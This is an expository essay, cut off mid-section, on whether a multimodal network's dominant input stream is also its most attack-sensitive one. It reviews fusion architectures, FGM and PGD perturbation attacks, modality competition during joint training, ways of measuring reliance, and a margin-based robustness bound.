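# Whether a multimodal network's dominant input stream is its predictable point of attack

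## Fusion networks, single-stream attacks, and the difference between reliance and sensitivity

A multimodal network is a neural network that makes a single prediction from more than one kind of data about the same event. A video classifier may use the soundtrack as well as the frames. A self-driving car may look for pedestrians with cameras and LiDAR, a sensor that measures distance by laser and returns a cloud of 3D points. Each kind of data, together with the part of the network that processes it (its encoder), is a stream. The fusion part combines the streams' features into one prediction. In joint training, the encoders and the fusion part learn together from one loss on the shared task.

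Joint training often produces a network with a dominant stream, the one on which most of its correct predictions depend. That stream seems the obvious one to attack. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of attacks on models that combine language with images, audio or video, lists imbalanced reliance as a structural vulnerability. It says uneven susceptibility arises because components "assign unequal weight or robustness to different input channels". Weight is how much a stream counts in the decision, while robustness concerns how easily a small change to the stream moves the output. Ranking a network's streams by weight can give the opposite order from ranking them by sensitivity to small changes.

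### A two-stream classifier

Yang, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying and Enhancing Multi-modal Robustness with Modality Preference*, base their theory on about the simplest network that has the problem. An input $x$ has two parts, say the frames $x^{(1)}$ and the sound $x^{(2)}$ of a clip. An encoder $\phi^{(1)}$ turns the frames into a list of features, and a second encoder $\phi^{(2)}$ does the same for the sound. The network joins the two lists end to end and multiplies the result by a weight matrix $W$ with one row per class. Some columns of $W$ only ever meet features of the frames and the others only ever meet features of the sound, so the class scores, or logits, split into one term per stream plus a constant:

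$$h(x) = W^{(1)}\phi^{(1)}(x^{(1)}) + W^{(2)}\phi^{(2)}(x^{(2)}) + b$$

The network predicts the class with the highest logit. Changing the sound alters only the second term. To make a correct prediction wrong through the sound alone, an attacker has to shift that term enough to erase the right class's lead, which comes from both terms together. The sum doesn't compare the streams with each other, so the clean stream protects the prediction only by the amount it contributes to that lead.

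Designers can also join streams at other points. In early fusion, the streams merge at or near the raw data, as when a system attaches image features to LiDAR points before any 3D detector runs. In intermediate fusion, separate encoders run first and the network joins their features, as in the classifier above. In late fusion, each stream produces its own prediction and a rule such as averaging combines them. Usage of these terms varies. *Fusion Is Not Enough* (Cheng, Choi and colleagues, 2023), a study of attacks on driving systems, uses "early" for both data-level and feature-level fusion.

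The output splits cleanly into separate terms only when the streams' features are joined and passed to a linear output layer. *Understanding and Measuring Robustness of Multimodal Learning* (Vishwamitra, Hu and colleagues, 2021) describes two common alternatives. Some networks multiply the streams' features element by element, and others pass both streams through a transformer, whose attention layers mix them repeatedly. In either design, the effect of changing one stream depends on the current values of the other. Yang, Wei and colleagues, who try their method on a transformer, report that both inputs influence each of its internal tokens, which breaks the assumption behind their theory.

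Training fixes $W$ in the classifier above, which then applies the same weights to every input. A gated network instead recomputes the streams' weights for each input, so it could reduce the camera's share in a night scene, for instance. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2022) use such a gate as a defence in *Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries*. A side network estimates the probability that each stream disagrees with the rest, and the fusion layer then gives more weight to a combination that leaves out the suspect stream. With a gate, the dominant stream may differ between inputs, and an attacker gains a second route because a perturbation can change the weights as well as the features.

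### Perturbations, budgets and two standard attacks

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input that someone has chosen so as to make the network's output wrong. In a single-stream attack the change touches one stream and the others stay clean. Yang, Lin and colleagues define the perturbation of stream $i$ as

$$\delta^{(i)} = \arg\max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon} \mathcal{L}\big(f(x_i + \delta,\; x_{-i}),\; y\big)$$

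The attacker chooses the change $\delta$ to stream $i$, of size at most $\epsilon$, that makes the loss $\mathcal{L}$ largest for the true label $y$, leaving the other streams $x_{-i}$ unchanged. The limit $\epsilon$ is the perturbation budget, and the norm, marked $p$, measures the size of the change. The $\ell_2$ norm is ordinary length, the square root of the sum of squares. An $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5 lets an attacker change one pixel by 0.5, or ten thousand pixels by 0.005 each. An $\ell_\infty$ budget instead caps the change to each individual value.

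Nobody can search all such changes, so attackers follow the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, the direction in which the loss climbs fastest. The fast gradient method (FGM) takes one step in that direction and spends the whole budget on it:

$$\delta = \epsilon \, \frac{\nabla_x \mathcal{L}}{\|\nabla_x \mathcal{L}\|_2}$$

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the idea in an $\ell_\infty$ form that keeps only the sign of each gradient component. The version above, which divides by the gradient's length, appears as "Fast Gradient $L_2$" in the survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018). Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. If a step leaves the allowed set, PGD moves to the nearest point inside it. Mądry, Makelov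 and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, ran PGD from many random starting points and found that the runs ended at very similar losses. They concluded that other gradient-based attacks would be unlikely to do much better.

Results tables often list robust accuracy, which is accuracy on inputs that the stated attack has perturbed within the stated budget, under both FGM and PGD. The FGM figure is usually higher. FGM is a one-step attack designed for speed, as *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) stresses, and it may not find the most damaging change available. The gap can be wide. When Yang, Wei and colleagues attacked both streams at once, with an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5, in a jointly trained network for VGGSound, a dataset of video with sound, accuracy fell from 49.6% on clean clips to 15.7% under FGM and 5.6% under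 PGD. Even the PGD figure is an upper bound on the network's accuracy against a perfect attacker.

Comparing two streams is harder than studying a single input because a change of 0.5 in pixel values is not equivalent to a change of 0.5 in a spectrogram. Yang, Wei and colleagues give both streams the same numerical limit. Yang, Lin and colleagues allow 8/256 for video frames, 0.8 for audio and, for text, the replacement of one word per sentence. Vishwamitra and colleagues explain that text needs separate treatment because words are discrete and cannot be changed by a tiny amount. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerability-Aware Robust Multimodal Adversarial Training*, perturb the features inside the network and set each stream's budget as a fixed fraction of the length of its feature vector. I know of no neutral way to match budgets across streams, so any claim that one stream is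 weaker than another holds only for a particular way of matching them.

### Reliance and sensitivity

A network's reliance on an input stream is how much its performance drops when that stream is absent. To measure it, an evaluator gives the trained network a blank in place of the stream and counts how many correct predictions are lost. The dominant stream is the one whose absence causes the largest drop.

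Sensitivity is how much the output changes per unit of worst-case change to a stream's input. For a small $\ell_2$ budget $\epsilon$, the loss rises by roughly $\epsilon$ times the norm of its gradient with respect to that stream's input. Sensitivity is therefore a slope, and an evaluator measures it with the stream present and nearly intact.

Goodfellow and colleagues' argument about linear models shows how a model can rely little on an input and still be sensitive to changes in it. If a model multiplies its input $x$ by weights $w$, an input with a perturbation $\eta$ gives $w^\top x + w^\top \eta$. The first term is the input's contribution. The second is the damage, which depends on the weights and the perturbation but not on $x$. An input can contribute little because it matches the weights poorly, while the weights are large enough to magnify any change that matches them.

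For example, suppose a network chooses between two classes by the sign of a score, $s = a + 10\,b_1$. Stream A is the single number $a$, which is 4 or −4 and has the correct sign for 90% of inputs. Stream B is the pair $(b_1, b_2)$. The number $b_1$ is 0.2 or −0.2 and has the correct sign for 60% of inputs, independently of $a$. The number $b_2$ is always 4 and has zero weight in the score, like a constant background brightness in an image. The streams have almost equal $\ell_2$ lengths, 4 for A and about 4.005 for B.

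Stream A adds 4 or −4 to the score and stream B adds only 2 or −2, so A always determines the score's sign and clean accuracy is 90%.

| | Stream A | Stream B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with this stream set to zero | 60% | 90% |
| Movement of the score per unit of worst-case change | 1 | 10 |
| Accuracy under attack on this stream, $\ell_2$ budget 0.3 | 90% | 54% |
| Accuracy under attack on this stream, $\ell_2$ budget 0.7 | 90% | 0% |

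The attack rows follow from the sizes of the scores. The score has size 6 where both streams point to the correct class (54% of inputs) and size 2 where only A does (36%). A budget of 0.3 on B moves the score by 3, which flips the predictions in the second group, and a budget of 0.7 moves it by 7, which flips every correct prediction. The same budgets on A move the score by 0.3 and 0.7, which flips none of them. A removal test would correctly show that the network can do without B, but an evaluator who then protected only A would leave the network exposed to small changes in B.

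Without the idle number $b_2$, stream B would have a length of only 0.2, and a change of 0.7 would be more than three times that. An evaluator who set budgets as a fraction of each stream's length would then find A the weaker stream. But images and spectrograms have thousands of values, so a large input can easily contain a faint signal that the network weights heavily.

The two rankings can also coincide. Kim and Ghosh (2019), in *On Single Source Robustness in Deep Fusion Models*, describe a linear model in which two sensors carry the same information at the same scale and the model divides its weight between them unevenly. Suppose the shared information has a total weight of 10, split 1 and 9, and each sensor also carries some separate information with weight 1. An error of 0.1 in everything a sensor reports then shifts the prediction by 0.2 if it occurs in the first sensor and by 1.0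 if it occurs in the second. The sensor that contributes most also does the most damage when it is wrong, because the weight determines both when the sensors share a scale.

Some tests fall between removal and small perturbation. Vishwamitra and colleagues took 100 samples from a visual question-answering dataset and covered by hand the parts of each image that seemed to connect it with the question. Covering an average of 7.25% of the image fooled the model on half the samples. This deletes input, as a removal test does, but the results are poor evidence about reliance because the researchers chose the deletions to cause errors, as an attacker would.

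An evaluator will often know which stream dominates, since a removal test is easy to run and needs no attack code. Algebra cannot settle whether knowing this alone is enough to identify the stream whose perturbation, at a stated budget, does the most harm. The weights in the toy case are hand-picked, and joint training may in practice produce networks more like Kim and Ghosh's example.

### Why the question matters for cameras and LiDAR

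A wrong answer could do the most harm in driving, where a second sensor is often treated as a defence in itself. Kim and Ghosh reason that the sensors share information, so one can partly make up for the other, and that a physical attack on one need not affect the other. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Sensor Fusion Models* (2020) offers some support, reporting that camera-LiDAR models withstood attacks on one sensor better than single-sensor models did, but Yang, Lin and colleagues found no significant advantage for their three-stream detectors on driving data.

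In these systems the dominant stream is usually LiDAR. Cheng and colleagues collect published scores for a detector called BEVFusion-PKU, in mean average precision, a detection measure that runs from 0 to 1. The version with both sensors scores 0.679, the LiDAR-only version 0.649 and the camera-only version 0.227. Because these models were trained separately, the scores show how useful each sensor is but give only indirect evidence of how much the combined model depends on it. To test that dependence, the researchers randomised some of the pixels or some of the LiDAR points given to fusion models, one sensor at a time. Randomising the LiDAR points reduced detection performance far more.

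Neither comparison involves a worst-case change. Random noise is a weak substitute for one because, as Goodfellow and colleagues observe, zero-mean noise has an expected dot product of zero with any fixed weights. So the evidence that LiDAR matters more is about reliance, and doesn't show how sensitive the network is to worst-case changes in the camera input.

The question matters in practice because some sensors cost more to attack than others. Tampering with LiDAR has required laser equipment or industrial-grade 3D printers, according to Cheng and colleagues, while an attack on the camera can use just a printed patch. If the dominant stream is the predictable point of attack, a carmaker can concentrate its defences on LiDAR, and the cost of attacking it offers some protection. If not, attacking the cheapest sensor may be enough to make the detector fail.

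## Why joint training comes to rely on one stream

When separate encoders feed one output layer, what one encoder learns can affect the other only through the error in their combined prediction. *Balanced Multimodal Learning via On-the-fly Gradient Modulation* (Peng, Wei and colleagues, 2022) calculates how this affects the gradients, which explains a good part of why one stream comes to dominate.

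### The error that all encoders share

Take the additive classifier again, with sound and frames as its two streams. Training lowers the cross-entropy loss $\mathcal{L}$, the negative logarithm of the probability $p_y$ that the network assigns to the right class $y$. The network gets its probabilities from the softmax function, which exponentiates each logit and divides by the total. The derivative of the loss with respect to the logit of class $c$ is then

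$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial h_c} = p_c - \mathbb{1}[c = y]$$

This is the error signal. It is negative for the right class, positive for the others, and close to zero everywhere once the network is confident and correct. By the chain rule, the gradient for the parameters $\theta^v$ of the vision encoder is

$$\nabla_{\theta^v} \mathcal{L} = \sum_c \big(p_c - \mathbb{1}[c = y]\big)\, \nabla_{\theta^v}\big(W^v_c\, \phi^v(x^v)\big)$$

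The second factor involves only vision, but the first is the same in the audio encoder's gradient, because the probabilities come from the sum of both streams' logits. Once audio alone brings $p_y$ close to 1, the vision encoder gets almost no gradient, even if its features are still poor.

With two classes the size of the effect is easy to work out. Call the right class's logit minus the wrong one's the margin, and let $m_a$ and $m_v$ be what sound and frames add to it. The remaining error is

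$$1 - p_y = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,m_a + m_v}}$$

If neither stream has learned anything, both margins are 0 and the error is 0.5. If the audio margin is 3 and the vision margin is still 0, the error is about 0.047, so vision trains on about a tenth of the signal it would have without audio. At an audio margin of 5, the error is 0.0067, about a seventy-fifth of 0.5.

The suppression varies across clips. Suppose sound gives a margin of 3 on 90% of the clips and −3 on the rest. The average error is then 0.138, and roughly 70% of it comes from the clips that sound gets wrong, which are the ones where vision could help most. If that error lasted, it would train vision on those clips, but a large network can usually fit its hard training clips from the sound as well, by memorising them if necessary, and their error then disappears too.

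Both encoders get the same error at every step, so any difference between their gradients must come from the output weights and from how strongly each encoder's features respond to its parameters. The shared error therefore cannot put one stream ahead by itself, but it explains why a stream that has fallen behind tends to stay behind. *ReconBoost* (2024) also traces the problem to the shared gradient, and adds that a stream whose own gradient is inconsistent with the shared one gets stuck at a poor local optimum. It reports that audio dominates learning on CREMA-D, a set of short clips of actors speaking with one of six emotions, and that text dominates on MOSEI, which has text, audio and video.

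### What puts one stream ahead

Wu, Jastrzębski and colleagues proposed the greedy learner hypothesis in *Characterizing and Overcoming the Greedy Nature of Learning* (2022). According to this hypothesis, a jointly trained network comes to rely on the stream it can learn from fastest and doesn't go on to learn from the others.

They tested the idea on a network that differs from the additive classifier. It has one branch per stream, and fusion modules link the branches at several layers. Each module summarizes both branches' features and uses the two summaries together to rescale the features in each branch. Each branch makes its own prediction, the loss is the sum of the two cross-entropies, and the network's final answer is the average of the two predictions. The branches therefore don't share a single error, but one encoder can still be undertrained. The RGB branch's loss, for example,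 can fall because the branch gets better at processing RGB or because the fusion modules bring in useful information from the other stream. If the other stream is quicker to learn from, little error remains to train the RGB encoder.

To measure reliance, Wu and colleagues take the trained network and replace one stream's summaries in the fusion modules with their averages over the training set. The other branch then has only its own stream to go on. If $A(f_0)$ is the normal accuracy of branch 0 and $A(f_0')$ its accuracy after this cut, the conditional utilization rate of stream $m_1$ given $m_0$ is

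$$u(m_1 \mid m_0) = \frac{A(f_0) - A(f_0')}{A(f_0)}$$

For a network that recognises hand gestures from RGB and depth video, the rate was 0.63 for depth given RGB and 0.01 for RGB given depth. The RGB branch therefore lost 63% of its accuracy without depth information, while the depth branch lost 1% without RGB.

The companion measure, the conditional learning speed, compares how strongly training has updated two sets of parameters by step $t$. For any set $\theta$, let $U_t(\theta)$ be the running total of its squared gradient length divided by its own squared length:

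$$U_t(\theta) = \sum_{i \le t} \frac{\|G_i\|^2}{\|\theta_i\|^2}, \qquad s_t(m_1 \mid m_0) = \log U_t(\theta_0') - \log U_t(\theta_0)$$

Here $\theta_0$ are the parameters of branch 0's encoder, $\theta_0'$ are the fusion parameters that carry the other stream's information into branch 0, and $G_i$ is the gradient at step $i$. A positive value means the branch has been learning faster from the other stream than from its own.

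Wu and colleagues then trained 27 to 80 networks per dataset, with different learning rates and random starting weights, and calculated the difference between each network's two utilization rates. A difference of 0 means the network uses both streams equally, and a difference near 1 or −1 means only one stream matters.

| Dataset | Streams | Accuracy of each stream alone | Size of the average gap |
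|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | Coloured image, grey digit | 41%, 99% | 0.3 |
| ModelNet40 | Front view, rear view of a 3D object | 89%, 88% | 0.1 |
| NVGesture | RGB video, depth video | 78% for the better one | 0.4 |

When the researchers used the same stream for both inputs, the average gap was about zero. The gaps in learning speed were distributed much like the gaps in utilization. Stronger L1 regularisation, a penalty that pushes weights to zero, worsened the imbalance on ModelNet40.

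Colored MNIST shows that the stream a network learns fastest need not be the best one. Colour predicts the digit almost perfectly in the training set but poorly in the validation set. The joint network reached 45% accuracy, close to what colour alone achieves, while a network given only the grey digits reached 99%. The dataset is artificial, and ordinary pairs of sensors don't behave quite like this.

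One weakness of the hypothesis is how Wu and colleagues define greed. They score a training process by its average gap over many runs, so a process that always produced a completely one-sided network would score zero if the stream it relied on varied at random. The result for duplicated inputs therefore shows that training doesn't consistently favour either copy, but individual networks could still be one-sided. The link between speed and reliance is also mostly a correlation, though speeding up the slower stream did reduce the gesture gap from about 0.4 to 0.3.

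*Modality Competition* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2022) derives mathematically how joint training can come to favour one stream at random. In its model, each of $K$ classes has one characteristic feature in each stream, and the features of different classes are orthogonal. An input usually contains its own class's feature strongly, along with a few weaker features from other classes and some noise. With a small probability $\mu_r$, stream $r$ is "insufficient" for that input, meaning its own class's feature is weaker than those from other classes. Each encoder has a single layer, the network adds the encoders' outputs, and the final weights are fixed at 1. The activation function is a smoothed ReLU that behaves like $x^q$ near zero, with $q$ at least 3.

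That power does most of the work in the proof. Let $\Gamma$ be the best match between a class's feature and any neuron in the encoder. Early in training it grows by roughly

$$\Gamma_{t+1} \approx \Gamma_t + \eta A\, \Gamma_t^{\,q-1}$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $A$ is roughly constant. With $q = 3$ the growth rate depends on the square of $\Gamma$, and a small lead widens quickly. Treat time as continuous, set $\eta A$ to 1, and start two streams at 0.011 and 0.010. By the time the leader reaches 1, the other has only reached about 0.1, so a lead of 10% has become tenfold. Under plain exponential growth at equal rates it would have stayed at 10%.

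Both chance and signal strength determine which stream leads. For $q = 3$, the leading stream is the one with the larger product of initial match and average signal strength. Even a stream with a far weaker signal has some chance of leading. Because the streams share one error, the leading stream then reduces the loss while the other stream's match stays near its starting level until training has almost converged.

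Huang, Lin and colleagues prove that a network trained on stream $r$ alone reaches a test error of about $\mu_r$, and that the joint network's test error is about $p_1\mu_1 + p_2\mu_2$, where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the streams' chances of winning and sum to nearly 1. The joint network's error is thus roughly a weighted average of the two single-stream errors, so it never does better than the best single-stream network. They also show that a losing encoder, tested alone, has an error of at least $1/K$, which they describe as "almost random guessing". This description overstates the bound, which with 100 classes guarantees an error of at least 1%, while guessing would give 99%.

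The competition runs separately for each class, so a network may recognise some classes mainly by text and others mainly by image. An attacker who relied on one overall ranking of the streams would miss these differences. Huang, Lin and colleagues see signs of them in a classifier for shop items. When they froze the image encoder from joint training and tested it alone, its accuracy was zero on classes such as "fabric" and "business", which an image-only network had recognised to some extent.

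### How long a one-stream phase lasts

A linear model small enough to solve by hand shows what controls the length of the phase. *Balancing Multi-modal Sensor Learning via Multi-objective Optimization* (2025) uses a two-layer regression network of this general kind to illustrate how training comes to favour one sensor. Let each stream be a single number, $x_A$ or $x_B$, with mean 0 and variance 1, and let the network predict $\hat{y} = a^2 x_A + b^2 x_B$. The squares stand for two equal weights in a row, one in the encoder and one in the fusion part. Write $c_A$ and $c_B$ for the streams' covariances with the target and $\rho$ for their covariance with each other. Gradient descent on the squared error, in very small steps, gives

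$$\frac{da}{dt} = a\,(c_A - a^2 - \rho\, b^2), \qquad \frac{db}{dt} = b\,(c_B - b^2 - \rho\, a^2)$$

Both weights start at a tiny value $\varepsilon$ and at first grow exponentially, at rates $c_A$ and $c_B$. Suppose $c_A$ is larger. Stream A is then in use by about $t_A = \ln(1/\varepsilon)/c_A$, when $a^2$ has settled near $c_A$. From that moment B's growth rate is only $c_B - \rho\, c_A$, its covariance with the part of the target that A leaves unexplained. This is the shrinking shared error again, in its squared-error form. The time at which the network starts to use B follows:

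$$\frac{t_B}{t_A} \approx 1 + \frac{c_A - c_B}{c_B - \rho\, c_A}$$

With $c_A = 0.8$, $c_B = 0.6$ and uncorrelated streams, the network takes a third longer to learn to use B than A. With $\rho = 0.7$, it takes six times as long as for A. At $\rho = 0.75$, stream B adds nothing, and the network never learns to use it. In this model, overlap between sensors therefore prolongs the period in which the network uses only one of them, even though that overlap is the usual reason for hoping that one can stand in for the other.

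The length of the one-stream phase also depends on where the streams merge. If they merge at the input, the prediction is $v(u_A x_A + u_B x_B)$. The shared weight $v$ multiplies both streams, so $u_A$ and $u_B$ grow together from the start and the one-stream phase disappears. Theoretical work on deep linear multimodal networks shows that merging the streams at a deeper layer makes the phase longer. In a network with more parameters than the training data can determine, a long phase can leave a permanent bias towards one stream and reduce accuracy on new data. The error argument alone makes this plausible, since the first stream may fit the whole training set before the second has learned much. The results hold for linear networks and extend to nonlinear ones in certain settings.

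Experiments on nonlinear networks have found early deficits that more training fails to repair. In *Adaptive Unimodal Regulation for Balanced Multimodal Information Acquisition*, Huang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained a network on CREMA-D. Its video stream reached 35.14% accuracy after 50 epochs, or passes through the training data, and 35.36% when they doubled the training to 100. When they instead slowed the audio encoder's learning early in training, the video stream reached 49.65%, which suggests that the early imbalance helped cause the final one.

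They track that early period with the trace of the Fisher information matrix, a measure of how much information an encoder is taking in. The trace rises steeply for audio but stays low for video, although it also rises steeply when video is trained alone. In their formulation the trace equals the average squared length of the encoder's gradient, so the curves mostly confirm that the video encoder was getting small gradients. The finding that longer training did not help is stronger evidence. *Understanding and Overcoming Cross-modal Fusion Bias in Multimodal Anomaly Detection* (2026) reports a similar pattern in three models that look for defects in RGB and depth images. In all three, one stream suppressed another that did well alone. Blurring the input images early in training also did damage that longer training could not undo, though that deficit was imposed by the experimenters and did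 not arise from competition.

Joint training may lead a network to rely on one stream even when the streams are similar. *Critical Learning Periods for Multisensory Integration in Deep Networks* (2022) used stereo and multi-view images, where the two sources are of the same kind and about equally informative, and still found that early periods in training determined how the network combined them. The paper also warns that conclusions from wide, shallow networks "do not transfer to deep networks in use in practice". This is a reason to treat the one-layer proof of modality competition as showing that the effect can occur, and to measure its size by experiment.

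An engineer can also change the outcome by choosing the starting weights. *Shaping Initial State Prevents Modality Competition in Multi-modal Fusion* (2025) trained an audio and a visual classifier separately, saved each at five stages, and started joint training from each of the 25 combinations. The length of solo training greatly changed the streams' initial strengths. The information available only from both streams together peaked at intermediate amounts of solo training and then fell. The dominant stream therefore depends partly on training history, so an attacker who knows only the sensors and the task may guess wrong.

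### Ways of measuring reliance

All these claims rest on some measure of how much a network uses a stream, and the measures in circulation can disagree.

The crudest way to predict which stream will dominate is to train a separate network on each and compare their accuracies. *Boosting Multimodal Learning via Disentangled Gradient Learning* (Wei, Luo and Luo, 2025) reports a clear case where this fails. On CREMA-D, a vision-only network reached 68.23% and an audio-only network 62.18%, but in the joint network, which reached 65.1%, the vision branch scored only 36.71% and the audio branch 59.62%. This result is consistent with the idea that the joint network comes to rely on the stream it learns from faster. It is hard to reconcile with Peng and colleagues' statement that the better-performing stream dominates, unless "better" means better early in training.

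A second approach, used by Peng and colleagues, is to freeze an encoder from the joint network and train a new classifier on its features. This shows what the encoder has learned, but the joint network may use little of it. An encoder with good features and tiny output weights would score well on this test but hardly affect the joint prediction.

Removing a stream tests the joint network itself, but the result depends on what replaces the stream. Wei and colleagues set the missing features to zero, whereas Wu and colleagues use training-set averages. In the additive classifier, zeros remove the stream's term from the logits. In a network with several fusion layers, zeros may be unlike anything the later layers received in training, so part of the lost accuracy may come from the unfamiliar input. Averages reduce this problem but don't eliminate it.

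Permutation, which Wu and colleagues mention as an existing method, replaces one stream of each example with the same stream from another randomly chosen example. The values stay realistic but no longer match the label. Permuting streams can rank them differently from removing them. Suppose a network decides by the sign of $a + b$, where $a$ is 4 or −4 and has the correct sign for 70% of inputs, and $b$ is 1 or −1 and has the correct sign for 90%. The sum always has the same sign as $a$, so accuracy is 70%. Removing A raises accuracy to 90%, and removing B changes nothing, so by accuracy lost the network appears to rely on A less than on B. Permuting A lowers accuracy to 50%, and permuting B changes nothing, so by this measure the network relies more on A. Permutation describes this network better, because its decisions always follow A. Training on something like Colored MNIST, where the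 quickly learned stream is misleading at test time, could produce such a case.

Shapley-style attribution comes from cooperative game theory. It averages a stream's contribution over every order in which one could add the streams. If $v(S)$ is accuracy with only the streams in $S$ present, then for two streams

$$\varphi_A = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[v(A) - v(\varnothing)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[v(AB) - v(B)\big]$$

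In Wei and colleagues' joint network on CREMA-D, audio gets 35.7 points and vision 12.8, assuming one-in-six accuracy with both streams blank. Removal gives audio 28.4 points and vision 5.5. The two methods give vision different shares of the credit, but with only two streams they always rank the streams in the same order, because the difference between the two scores is $v(A) - v(B)$ under either method.

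With three streams, removal and Shapley values can rank the streams differently. For example, either of two redundant cameras might add 30 points of accuracy, with no further gain from having both, while a microphone always adds 5. Removing one camera leaves accuracy unchanged and removing the microphone lowers it by 5 points, so removal ranks the microphone first. The Shapley values are 15 for each camera and 5 for the microphone, which rank the cameras first. Neither measure is obviously right for a single-stream attack, because an attacker who perturbs one camera leaves it switched on, and the network may keep combining its corrupted features with those of the intact camera.

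Even with two streams, published results for the same dataset can disagree about which one dominates. On Kinetics-Sounds, a collection of ten-second clips of human actions, Wei and colleagues report 48.72% for the vision branch and 43.35% for audio after ordinary joint training. Huang, Wei and colleagues report 36.01% for video and about 53% for audio. The joint accuracies are nearly the same, 64.45% and 65.67%. The training recipes or the ways of scoring a branch may differ enough to explain this, but either way, knowing the dataset isn't enough to tell which stream dominates.

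### The dominant stream is undertrained too

Wei and colleagues object that the usual explanation, in which a strong stream suppresses a weak one, accounts only for the weak stream. It implies that joint training should not harm the strong stream, but in their experiments it did.

| Dataset | Audio, alone → joint | Vision, alone → joint |
|---|---|---|
| CREMA-D | 62.18% → 59.62% | 68.23% → 36.71% |
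| Kinetics-Sounds | 48.70% → 43.35% | 54.60% → 48.72% |
| VGGSound | 45.13% → 43.18% | 30.68% → 20.55% |

They find the same with three streams on MOSI, a dataset of opinion videos, where the dominant text stream fell from 77.12% to 76.33%.

Wei and colleagues' explanation is a conflict between the encoders and the fusion part. Fusion works only if the second stream contributes to the right answer, but any such contribution reduces the error that reaches the first encoder, compared with what it would receive if trained alone. This holds for both encoders and worsens as training succeeds. Joint training could restore the first encoder's full gradient only if the second stream contributed nothing, and then there would be no fusion. On CREMA-D, Wei and colleagues find that the relevant factor for the audio encoder is close to zero after the twentieth epoch, and that the audio gradient falls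 rapidly from the same point.

To relate this to the earlier account, suppose that in the binary example sound now contributes a margin of 3 and vision a margin of 1.

| | Error signal if trained alone | Error signal in joint training | Share that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audio encoder (margin 3) | 0.047 | 0.018 | 38% |
| Vision encoder (margin 1) | 0.269 | 0.018 | 7% |

Each encoder loses training signal in proportion to what the other contributes, so the weaker stream loses more. Both accounts start from the same softmax error, but Peng and colleagues compare the two streams with each other, while Wei and colleagues compare each stream with the same stream trained alone. Peng and colleagues had already found, by training new classifiers on the frozen encoders of a VGGSound network, that both streams did worse than when trained alone, and that vision fell further.

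The derivation is less general than Wei and colleagues' wording suggests. It assumes that the other stream favours the right class. On a clip where vision is misleading, the joint error is larger than the solo error, so the audio encoder receives a larger gradient. With more than two classes, the published formula also omits the terms for the wrong classes. A smaller gradient at a given moment means slower learning, but it does not prove that final accuracy will be lower. The evidence for that has to come from the accuracy tables.

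Suppression can also explain more than Wei and colleagues allow. If the streams compete class by class, as in Huang, Lin and colleagues' proof, a stream that wins most classes still loses some, and its encoder will do worse on those than an encoder trained alone. The stream that wins more classes would then lose a little accuracy overall and the other would lose a lot, as on CREMA-D, where audio lost 2.6 points and vision 31.5. If each stream won about half the classes, both would lose similar amounts. The losses on Kinetics-Sounds, 5.4 and 5.9 points, fit that pattern, but mutual weakening of the gradients would also produce it. Comparing accuracy on each class before and after joint training could separate the two explanations. If competition is the cause, each encoder should fail on particular classes, whereas a general loss of gradient should lower accuracy more evenly.

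## The case for the relied-on stream as the best target

Yang, Wei and colleagues (ICLR 2024) argue that when training leads a network to prefer one stream, attacks on that stream can become much more effective than attacks on the other. Their argument rests on a theorem about the additive classifier. For each correct prediction, the theorem gives a size below which no perturbation can change the prediction.

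### The lead an attacker has to erase

Suppose the network correctly predicts class $y$, and class $j$ is the closest rival. The row $W_y^{(m)}$ contains the weights that turn stream $m$'s features into a score for class $y$, and $W_j^{(m)}$ does the same for class $j$. The stream supports $y$ over $j$ if its features have a positive dot product with the difference between these rows. Yang, Wei and colleagues define the stream's margin as that dot product divided by the length of the difference:

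$$\zeta_j^{(m)} = \frac{\big(W_y^{(m)} - W_j^{(m)}\big)\,\phi^{(m)}(x^{(m)})}{\big\|W_y^{(m)} - W_j^{(m)}\big\|_2}$$

Geometrically, the margin is the distance from the stream's features to the boundary where that stream scores the two classes equally. It is negative if the stream scores the rival class higher.

The length in the denominator is the integration factor, $c_j^{(m)} = \|W_y^{(m)} - W_j^{(m)}\|_2$. Multiplying a stream's margin by its integration factor gives the stream's contribution to the lead of $y$ over $j$. With the class label $j$ dropped from the symbols and the streams numbered below, the lead is

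$$N = h_y - h_j = c_1\zeta_1 + c_2\zeta_2 + \beta$$

The constant $\beta = b_y - b_j$ is the difference between the classes' biases, which no perturbation can change.

For example, suppose the integration factors are 2 and 1, the margins are 2.5 and 1, and $\beta$ is zero. Stream 1 then contributes 5 to the lead and stream 2 contributes 1, so $N = 6$ and the prediction depends mostly on stream 1.

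### From the lead to a safe radius

An attacker changes inputs, so the argument also needs to know how far a change to the input can move a margin. The Lipschitz constant $\tau_m$ is the smallest number for which

$$|\zeta_m(x^{(m)}) - \zeta_m(x'^{(m)})| \le \tau_m \,\|x^{(m)} - x'^{(m)}\|_2$$

Moving the input by a distance $d$ therefore changes the margin by at most $\tau_m d$. A fragile stream is one with a large $\tau_m$.

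Now suppose an attacker perturbs only stream 1 and just reaches a tie between $y$ and $j$. The lead has fallen from $N$ to zero, and neither stream 2's term nor the bias has moved, so the whole fall comes from stream 1:

$$N = c_1\big(\zeta_1(x^{(1)}) - \zeta_1(x'^{(1)})\big) \le c_1\tau_1\,\|x^{(1)} - x'^{(1)}\|_2$$

Dividing by $c_1\tau_1$ gives a lower bound on the size of the perturbation, and the same steps give one for stream 2:

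$$\|x^{(1)} - x'^{(1)}\|_2 \ge \frac{N}{c_1\tau_1}, \qquad \|x^{(2)} - x'^{(2)}\|_2 \ge \frac{N}{c_2\tau_2}$$

Yang, Wei and colleagues call the product $\eta_m = c_m\tau_m$ the stream's vulnerability indicator. The two bounds have the same numerator and differ only in this indicator.

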